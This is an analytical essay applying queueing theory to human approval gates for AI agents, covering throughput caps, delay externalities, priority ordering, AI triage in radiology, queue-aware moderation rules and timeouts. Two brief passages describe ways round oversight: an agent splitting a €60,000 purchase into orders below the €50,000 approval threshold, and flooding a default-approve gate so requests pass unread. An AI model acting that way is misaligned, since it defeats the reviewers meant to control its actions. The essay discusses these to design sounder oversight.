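None of these calculations includes the arrival rate. At the standard gate, an approval costs 6 minutes of the reviewer's pay whether 1 request arrives per hour or 9. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that some forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth have the same gap, because they multiply the share of tasks that AI can help with by the average saving per task. Such figures can be correct about pay but still predict output poorly, because they leave out the limit on reviewers' time and the delay each request causes for others.

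### The cap on finished tasks

If each task needs k approvals, c reviewers who each handle μ requests an hour can approve at most cμ/k tasks an hour. Five standard reviewers clear 50 requests an hour, so with four approvals per task they can finish at most 12.5 tasks an hour, whether there are 20 agents or 200. The usual method puts the cost at 24 minutes of wages per task, which assumes that the company can always buy more reviewer time.

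Four approvals per task is not extreme. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. With one approval every ten steps, a 40-step task needs four. Under the strictest of El-Ramly's four levels of oversight, a person approves every action, so the same task would need 40 approvals and the system could complete at most 1.25 tasks an hour.

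Rework lowers the cap further if the reviewers do it themselves. If one task in ten needs an hour of repairs, the average task takes 30 minutes of reviewers' time instead of 24, and the cap falls from 12.5 tasks an hour to 10.

Systems with almost the same accuracy can have very different throughput caps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also mentions two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If each review took 6 minutes, five reviewers could support about 128 tasks an hour from the first system and 169 from the second.

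A test that runs one task at a time cannot show how reviewers limit throughput. Suppose an agent works for 36 minutes on a task that also needs four 6-minute approvals. In the test a reviewer is always free, so the task takes an hour. At that rate, 20 agents would finish 20 tasks an hour, but five reviewers can approve only 12.5, so many of the agents would be idle while they wait for approval.

The cap is easy to calculate from the same data by dividing the reviewers' available hours by the human time per task. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies similar reasoning to *GDPval*. An expert needs 404 minutes to do a task by hand, while GPT-5 drafts it in about 4.5 minutes and the expert then spends 109 minutes reviewing the draft. Even if every draft were perfect, the process could be at most 404/113.5, or 3.6, times as fast as working by hand. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark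 said that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's time. If the expert redoes the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5's draft was not rated better than an expert's work, the speedup is 1.12. Running many agents at once means reviewers don't have to wait for drafts, but their output still can't exceed 404/109, or 3.7, times what they could produce by hand.

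Some models treat human time as a limit from the start. Under the cap in *Flow-by-Flow*, 100 hours of review a week would cover 250 tasks at 24 minutes each. The chatbot model of Montanari and colleagues assigns no wage to the person's time, so an extra task costs nothing while the person has time to spare. Once that time runs out, the company has to spend more on the chatbot to offset any further human work. In the earlier example, full spending resolves 40% of hard tasks and each takes a person an hour, so offsetting one hour of human work requires full spending on 2.5 more hard tasks.

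### The delay imposed on others

A gate can also do harm well below its cap, because each request delays the ones behind it. In the M/M/1 model, the average backlog is L = λ/(μ − λ), so requests spend a total of L request-hours at the gate in every hour. When the arrival rate rises slightly, this total grows at the rate

dL/dλ = μ/(μ − λ)²

This is the total time at the gate that one more request adds, in hours. The request's own time at the gate is only W = 1/(μ − λ). Differentiating Little's law, L = λW, separates the two parts:

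dL/dλ = W + λ × dW/dλ

The first term is the request's own time, and the second, λ/(μ − λ)², is the delay it adds for other requests. The table gives both for the standard gate.

| Requests per hour | Review time in the usual calculation | Request's own time at the gate | Delay to other requests | Total time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 5 | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
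| 8 | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 9 | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 9 hours | 10 hours |
| 9.5 | 6 minutes | 2 hours | 38 hours | 40 hours |

A 6-minute review can delay later requests by a total of 9 hours. At 9 requests an hour, the reviewer has an average of 54 minutes of work waiting when a new request arrives. With only 6 spare minutes an hour, the reviewer would need an average of 9 hours to run out of work even without the new request. About 81 other requests arrive in that time, and each waits 6 minutes longer because of the new one, for a total of 8.1 hours. The other 0.9 hours of delay fall on requests that arrive after that, while the reviewer gradually catches up on the extra review.

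Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) made this problem explicit for queues, according to Hassin and Haviv in *To Queue or Not to Queue*. Naor modeled customers who see the length of the queue and join if the service is worth more to them than their own wait. Suppose an answer at the standard gate is worth an hour of waiting, and 10 requests arrive per hour. Joining is then worthwhile for a newcomer as long as fewer than 10 requests are at the gate. But the total benefit is greatest if newcomers stay away once there are 4.

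In *Pricing Computer Services*, Mendelson (1985) studied company computing centers and derived, for a wide range of queues, the split between the delay a user bears and the delay that user imposes on others. Mendelson concluded that standard cost accounting is misleading for these centers because delay takes up users' time, which never appears in the center's accounts. As partial evidence, Mendelson compared Dartmouth College, where computing was free, with a similar system at MIT. Dartmouth's users consumed about 30% more processing time but spent more than three times as many hours at their terminals. The two universities probably differed in other ways, so this is only a rough illustration.

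A company that adds agents one at a time can make the same mistake. If an answer is worth an hour of delay, each request's own time alone would justify sending 9 requests an hour to the standard gate, but the company should stop at 6.8 because each request also delays others.

Long reviews do disproportionate harm. Jacobovic and Mandjes (2022), in *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes*, start from a formula by Haviv and Ritov for the average delay that a review of length x causes for others:

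λx/(2(1 − ρ)) × (λE[S²]/(1 − ρ) + x)

Here S is the review time of an ordinary request. At the earlier gate, which runs at 80% utilization, nine reviews in ten last 2 minutes and the tenth lasts 42. A 2-minute review delays other requests by a total of 81 minutes, and a 42-minute review delays them by almost 38 hours. The long review costs 21 times as much in wages but causes 28 times as much delay. Jacobovic and Mandjes prove that each extra minute of review adds at least as much delay for other requests as the minute before it, in every case and not just on average.

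### Comparing a gated design with an autonomous one

A statement such as "approval makes tasks take 20% longer" means little without the utilization, because the delay depends on load. Suppose an agent takes 30 minutes per task and the standard gate then reviews the result. The 6 minutes of review alone add 20%, but with time in the queue included, the penalty is 25% at 2 tasks an hour, 100% at 8 and 400% at 9.5. If 12 tasks an hour arrive, the gated design also loses output, because it finishes only 10 an hour while the autonomous design finishes all 12.

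For a fair comparison, testers should therefore run both designs at several loads and report the reviewers' utilization at each. They should also report the average wait and a high percentile, such as the wait that one request in 20 exceeds. The results should include the throughput at saturation, which testers can find by adding agents until tasks finished per hour stop rising, and the human time per task, including later rework.

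Human time per task should be measured with an ordinary average, because capacity depends on total hours. Lijo reanalyzed a study by the AI evaluator METR, in which experienced programmers worked on 246 issues with or without AI. The data show that AI made the work take 19% or 24% longer, depending on the kind of average. The lower figure comes from a geometric mean, which gives less weight to long tasks. At the gate with 2-minute and 42-minute reviews, the geometric mean is 2.7 minutes, which would suggest a capacity of 22 requests an hour instead of the actual 10.

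Testers also need to check review quality under load, since reviewers may keep the queue short by checking less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known errors into the requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch. For real past cases, it suggests working out the right answer without time pressure, then comparing it with what reviewers catch under their actual workload. It also recommends tracking the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour and how long reviewers spend on each request.

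Without a measure of errors, the autonomous design would nearly always look better, because nobody has to wait. Lijo proposes a break-even figure, which is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the share of tasks with an error that gets through. If removing the standard gate saved 6 minutes of reviewers' time per request and let through 2 more errors per 100 requests, the break-even would be 300 minutes, so removing the gate would be worthwhile on that basis only if an average error took less than 5 hours to fix. If a team also counted delay, the break-even would be higher at a busy gate than at a quiet one, so the answer again depends on load.

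### When cost per task is good enough

Cost per task is a good approximation when reviewers have time to spare. In the M/M/1 model, a request spends 1/(1 − ρ) times the review time at the gate, where ρ is the reviewer's utilization. The total time it adds, including delay to other requests, is 1/(1 − ρ)² times the review time. With one reviewer, this total is less than twice the review time up to a utilization of 29%. If five reviewers share a queue, the limit rises to about 65% by the Erlang C formula, because someone is usually free when a request arrives.

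These limits give an hour of delay the same weight as an hour of a reviewer's work, which is often too strict. For example, it may not matter whether an agent's overnight report is ready at 3:00 or 4:00. If an hour of delay matters only a hundredth as much as an hour of review, the delay at a gate with one reviewer adds less than 20% to the cost of a request up to 78% utilization. The delay doubles the cost at 90% utilization and multiplies it by five at 95%. The cap on finished tasks stays the same even when delay matters little.

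If reviewers can't use their spare time for other work, the company pays for that time too. At 50% utilization, it pays the standard gate's reviewer for 12 minutes per request, although each review takes 6. At 90%, it pays for 6.7 minutes, but requests wait much longer. The best utilization depends on how much delay matters. In one of Mendelson's examples, the best utilization for a computing center is 75% when users' time is cheap and about 38% when it is expensive, so idle capacity isn't necessarily wasteful.

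## Which changes to an approval gate shorten the wait?

Hiring more reviewers or letting them share a queue shortens the wait without removing any checks. A team that lacks the money or expertise for this can instead change which requests reach a person, in what order, and how long they may wait.

### Fewer requests

At the gate where nine requests in ten need 2 minutes and the tenth needs 42, the average wait is 60 minutes when 8 requests arrive per hour. If software approves all the 2-minute requests, the reviewer handles 90% fewer requests but has only 30% less work. Utilization falls from 80% to 56%, and the remaining requests wait about 27 minutes on average.

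In return, about 58 requests a day go through without human review. If one in 100 is dangerous, then about every two days the gate lets through a dangerous action that a careful reviewer could have stopped. The added risk is smaller if a classifier checks these requests, as in Claude Code's auto mode, or if reviewers were already approving them unread. Escalating fewer requests can even make the gate safer if reviewers tire as they do in Turan's simulation.

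Easy requests may also be the wrong ones to skip reviewing. Suppose that 1% of the easy requests and 10% of the long ones are dangerous, and that the reviewer catches them all. The reviewer stops one dangerous action for every 200 minutes spent on easy requests, and one for every 420 minutes spent on long ones. The team could save the same amount of time by skipping the review of about 3 of the roughly 6 long requests a day. It would miss about half as many dangerous actions as it would by skipping the easy ones, and the average wait would fall further, to 16 minutes. Skipping long requests is the worse choice if they can do much more damage, which may be why they take so long to review.

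Agents can also try fewer actions that need approval. *SARC* suggests giving the agent's planner a summary of the rules so that it can avoid such actions, while the gate still checks any that it attempts. At a gate with one reviewer and 9 requests an hour, halving the requests cuts the average wait from 54 minutes to 5, but adding a second reviewer instead cuts it to 1.5. *SARC* is therefore wrong about such a gate when it argues that a saturated queue gains more from a planner that halves the requests than from extra operators. The argument works better for a team of ten, where halving the requests lowers utilization as much as hiring ten more people.

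A planner that avoids approvals may also find ways around them. In the purchasing example, the rule applies to single orders of €50,000 or more, so an agent could split a €60,000 purchase into two orders that nobody has to approve.

### Urgent requests first

Suppose a fifth of the 9 requests an hour at the standard gate are urgent. The reviewer always takes those first, but doesn't interrupt a review that has already started. An urgent request waits for the rest of the current review, which is 5.4 minutes on average (6 minutes, multiplied by the 90% chance that the reviewer is busy). It also waits for any urgent requests ahead of it. Urgent requests take up 18% of the reviewer's time, so their average wait is

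W₁ = 5.4 + 0.18W₁

which gives about 7 minutes. The other requests wait about 66 minutes, and the average over all requests is still 54.

The average stays the same because the order of review doesn't change how much reviewing remains to be done. As long as the reviewer never sits idle while requests wait and never breaks off a review, this leads to a conservation law:

ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ = ρWq

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of the reviewer's time that the two classes take up, W₁ and W₂ are their average waits, and Wq is the average wait when the reviewer handles requests in order of arrival. One class can wait less only if the other waits more.

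But the law weights each class by reviewing time, not by the number of requests, so putting a class with shorter reviews first lowers the average wait per request. At the gate with 2-minute and 42-minute reviews, doing the short ones first cuts their average wait from 60 minutes to 16 and raises the average wait for the long ones to 79. The average over all requests falls from 60 minutes to 22, and a person still checks every request.

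When requests differ in both urgency and length, the reviewer should rank them by the cost of an hour's delay divided by the expected review time, highest first. When two requests are next to each other in line, whichever goes first delays the other by its own review time. Suppose a code change needs 42 minutes and its delay costs 10 an hour, while a permission prompt needs 2 minutes and its delay costs 1 an hour. Taking the prompt first costs 10 × 2/60, or 0.33, and taking the code change first costs 1 × 42/60, or 0.70. The prompt should therefore go first, even though the code change is ten times as urgent.

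Prioritizing urgent requests works only if most requests aren't marked urgent. If agents or their users mark 80% of requests as urgent, the urgent requests wait 19 minutes at 90% utilization, and the rest wait more than 3 hours.

### AI triage in radiology

Some hospitals use AI software that flags scans with signs of an emergency and moves them to the front of the radiologist's queue. A radiologist still reads every scan, so researchers can use these hospitals to test the effect of reordering alone.

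Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration built a queueing model of triage software in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023). In their example, one radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan, and one patient in ten has the disease. The software flags 95% of those patients and about one in nine of the others, so roughly half of its flags are false alarms. It saves patients with the disease only a few minutes on average when the radiologist is busy 30% of the time, but about 36 minutes at 80%, when the average wait would otherwise be 40 minutes. The software would save no time if it flagged every scan.

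In the model, the radiologist breaks off the current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. At the gate with 2-minute and 42-minute reviews, interrupting the long reviews would cut the average wait for short requests from 16 minutes to 19 seconds, but long requests would spend an average of 13 more minutes at the gate. These figures exclude the time a person needs to get back into an interrupted review.

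*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's predictions with records of 11,252 chest scans at an academic hospital. The hospital had begun using AI to flag pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The table gives results for patients who had a clot. The utilization figures are calculated from the gaps between scans and the average reading time of about 6 minutes.

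| | Working hours | Nights, weekends and holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between scans of all kinds | 2.2 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Utilization with three radiologists | 95% | 64% |
| Average time to first report before AI | 69 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Average time to first report with AI | 47 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Measured saving | 22 minutes | 3 minutes, not significant |
| Saving the model predicted | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |

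Reordering can't save a patient more time than they would have spent waiting. By the Erlang C formula, the average wait without AI would be about 35 minutes in working hours and a little over 2 minutes at other times. A fourth radiologist would have cut the average wait in working hours to about 2 minutes for all patients, so the software would have saved almost no time. But the software delays other patients by less than a minute, because it flags only about 0.5% of all the scans these radiologists read.

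The close match between model and measurement depends partly on an assumed number of radiologists, because the records don't show how many were available. Thompson and colleagues ran the model with two to five and compared the measurements with the result for three, because the department typically has three or four. With four, the model would have predicted almost no saving in working hours. The study also had no control group, and the researchers excluded about a third of the scans because the recorded times were impossible.

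The model also underestimates the time to report outside working hours. It predicts about 15 minutes for waiting and reading, but reports took 45, so much of the delay must have come from something other than the queue. Still, the measured saving was large when the radiologists were busy and small when they were not, as queueing theory predicts. The researchers suggest that differences in workload explain why earlier studies of such software disagreed.

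### Rules that respond to the queue

A filter with a fixed threshold sends the same kinds of requests to people whether the queue is empty or full. Lykouris and Weng designed a rule for content moderation that takes the queue into account. When a post arrives, the AI system identifies its type and keeps or removes it according to the average harm of that type. It then decides whether a person should check the decision. It sends the post to the reviewers only if

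βrℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected loss per period from leaving the automatic decision unchecked, ℓ is the number of periods people view the post, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β sets how readily the system sends posts for review. Free reviewers take the oldest post of the type for which Q times the review speed is largest.

Suppose posts stay in view for 800 periods, a wrong decision causes a loss of 1 per period, and β is 1/40. If half the posts of a type are harmful, the automatic decision is wrong half the time, so r is 0.5. The system sends these posts to review as long as no more than 10 of them are waiting. If 95% of a type are harmful, the system removes them and is wrong 5% of the time, so it sends them to review only if at most one is waiting. The rule caps each type's queue, and the cap is higher for types where human judgment is worth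 more.

Lykouris and Weng compare the rule with an ideal system that has the same review capacity but answers without delay. They prove that the rule's extra loss grows at most with the square root of ℓ, while a fixed threshold's extra loss can grow in proportion to ℓ. If posts stay in view 100 times as long, the bound for the rule grows 10-fold, while the fixed threshold's extra loss can grow 100-fold. They also prove that, in some settings, no fixed deterministic rule can achieve slower growth than the square root.

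They tested the rule in a simulation of 500,000 periods in which posts arrived more than 50% faster than the reviewers could handle them. The rule's extra loss stayed close to zero. Five rules that ignored the backlog did much worse, including one that adjusted to the arrival rate and the number of reviewers on duty. The simulation used only two types of post, and the model assumes that reviewers are always right.

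If the system has to learn how harmful each type of post is, a long queue can keep it from getting the reviews it needs. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, half of all text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. The queue of text posts is always longer, so the reviewers never reach a video, and the system goes on keeping harmful videos because it has no evidence against them. Their solution is to send a post to a separate queue when the system is too unsure how harmful its type is. Reviewers always serve this queue first, but it holds only one post at a time, so it takes up little of their time. An approval gate that filters out easy requests has the same problem, so the team could check a random sample of them.

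The rule of Montanari and colleagues decides when to pay for the chatbot in their model. One task arrives in each period, and the chatbot comes on for it when

rpQ ≥ V

where r is the cost of leaving a task of this type unfinished, p is the chatbot's chance of resolving it, and Q is the number of such tasks already waiting. A larger V saves chatbot costs but allows longer queues. The person works on the type with the largest product of r, Q and service speed. At first, the system doesn't know the success rates or service speeds, so it uses optimistic estimates and corrects them as results come in.

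Montanari and colleagues compare the rule with the best policy that knows all the rates. They prove that the rule's total extra loss over T tasks grows only slightly faster than √T, so the extra loss per task shrinks toward zero. They also prove that the backlog grows more slowly than the number of tasks. Both results assume the person would have some time to spare if the chatbot attempted every task.

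The rule can still allow long waits, because the model penalizes unfinished tasks only at the end. The proof sets V to √T, which is 100 for 10,000 tasks. One task type in the simulation has an r of 2.3 and a p of 0.82, so with accurate estimates the chatbot comes on only when 54 such tasks are waiting. A team that cares about delay would need a much smaller V.

The simulation had five types of task, all with invented rates. Without the chatbot, the person would have had about 2.5 times as much work as they could do. The rule cost less than three alternatives, but two were weak because they kept the chatbot always on or always off and ranked task types by r times service speed, regardless of the backlog. As described, this ranking can assign the person to a type with no tasks waiting.

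Both rules use the length of the queue to measure how scarce human time is. As the queue grows, the AI system decides more cases by itself, so people check the least when the gate is busiest. Content moderators can limit the damage by removing a harmful post later. For actions that nobody can undo, the automatic decision in a busy period would have to be a refusal.

### Deadlines and default denial

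If a gate fails *SARC*'s test because the average wait is longer than the time people have to easily undo the action, the team has to add operators, block the action outright, or change the escalation rule.

For the last option, *SARC* recommends a stricter rule that escalates earlier. An earlier warning could give people more time, but by *SARC*'s formula a stricter rule escalates more requests, which lengthens the wait.

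*SARC* requires denial by default for every escalation, as in the purchasing example. It rejects approval by default because that would remove human oversight when the operators were overloaded.

We can calculate how often the default would apply. Suppose the standard gate refuses any request that nobody has started to review within a time t. If e = exp(−(μ − λ)t), the share of requests refused is

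ρ(1 − ρ)e / (1 − ρ²e)

| Requests per hour | Refused with a 10-minute limit | Refused with a 1-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 21% | 2% |
| 9 | 24% | 5% |
| 12 | 33% | 18% |

Under default approval, requests that wait past the time limit would go through unread. A gate with a 10-minute limit would let through one request in eight unread, even when running at half its capacity. An agent or an attacker could raise this share by flooding the gate with harmless requests.

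Default denial prevents this, but a timeout in *SARC* ends the agent's run, so a legitimate task fails. If the agent starts again and resubmits the request, it adds to the backlog. The true refusal rate in the purchasing example would also be higher than in the table, because the manager has to finish the review within 600 seconds, not just start it.

### Caps on pending requests

A cap refuses new requests when too many are already at the gate, so the agent gets an immediate refusal instead of a late decision. At 9 requests an hour, the earlier cap of 10 cuts the average wait at the standard gate from 54 minutes to 22 but turns away 5% of requests. A cap of 4 cuts the wait to 8 minutes but turns away 16%. If agents hold the refused requests and try again later, much of the wait moves from the gate to the agents.

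Unlike agents at a blocking gate, agents that keep working while they wait need an explicit limit on pending requests. Without one, a single agent could fill the queue.

One of the failures listed in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* is oversight that becomes saturated before people can intervene. A team can detect this early by forecasting the wait from the current backlog. At the standard gate, a request with two others ahead of it has an expected wait of 12 minutes. If people can undo the action for only 10 minutes, the answer will probably be late, so the system can refuse the request at once or call in another reviewer instead of waiting for the deadline to pass. This forecast is more useful than *SARC*'s comparison with the long-run average wait, which is the same in quiet and busy hours.

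### The best remedy depends on the load

The table compares the remedies at the standard gate. The waits are averages over the requests that someone reviews.

| Change | Wait at 50% utilization | Wait at 90% utilization | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 minutes | 54 minutes | None |
| Second reviewer on the same queue | 24 seconds | 1.5 minutes | Another person's time |
| Random fifth of requests skip review | 4 minutes | 15 minutes | No human check on those requests |
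| Urgent fifth goes first | 3 minutes if urgent, 7 if not | 7 minutes if urgent, 66 if not | Longer waits for the rest |
| At most 4 requests at the gate | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 3% or 16% refused |
| Refusal after 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 12% or 24% refused |

At 50% utilization, no remedy can save more than 6 minutes on average, so a team usually has little reason to give up checks or refuse requests. Taking short requests first is still worthwhile if review times are very uneven, because it doesn't reduce oversight. At the gate with 2-minute and 42-minute reviews, it cuts the average wait from 15 minutes to 10.

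At 90% utilization, a second reviewer helps most. The next best option is to take short requests first, where the team can recognize them. At the uneven gate, this cuts the average wait from 135 minutes to 35 without skipping any reviews, although long requests then wait about 3 hours. Filtering comes next, because removing a fifth of the requests cuts the wait by almost three-quarters. A tool that cut the average review from 6 minutes to 5 would shorten the wait about as much, but AI tools for code review haven't reliably reduced people's work. Caps and deadlines shorten the wait mainly by refusing requests, so they are better for handling surges than for everyday use.

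When requests arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, reordering the queue can't stop the backlog from growing. To stop it, the team has to add reviewers, shorten reviews, send fewer requests or refuse some. Priority can still keep the wait short for the most important work. If 12 requests an hour reach the standard gate and a fifth of them are urgent, the urgent ones wait about 8 minutes on average, while the queue of other requests grows without limit.
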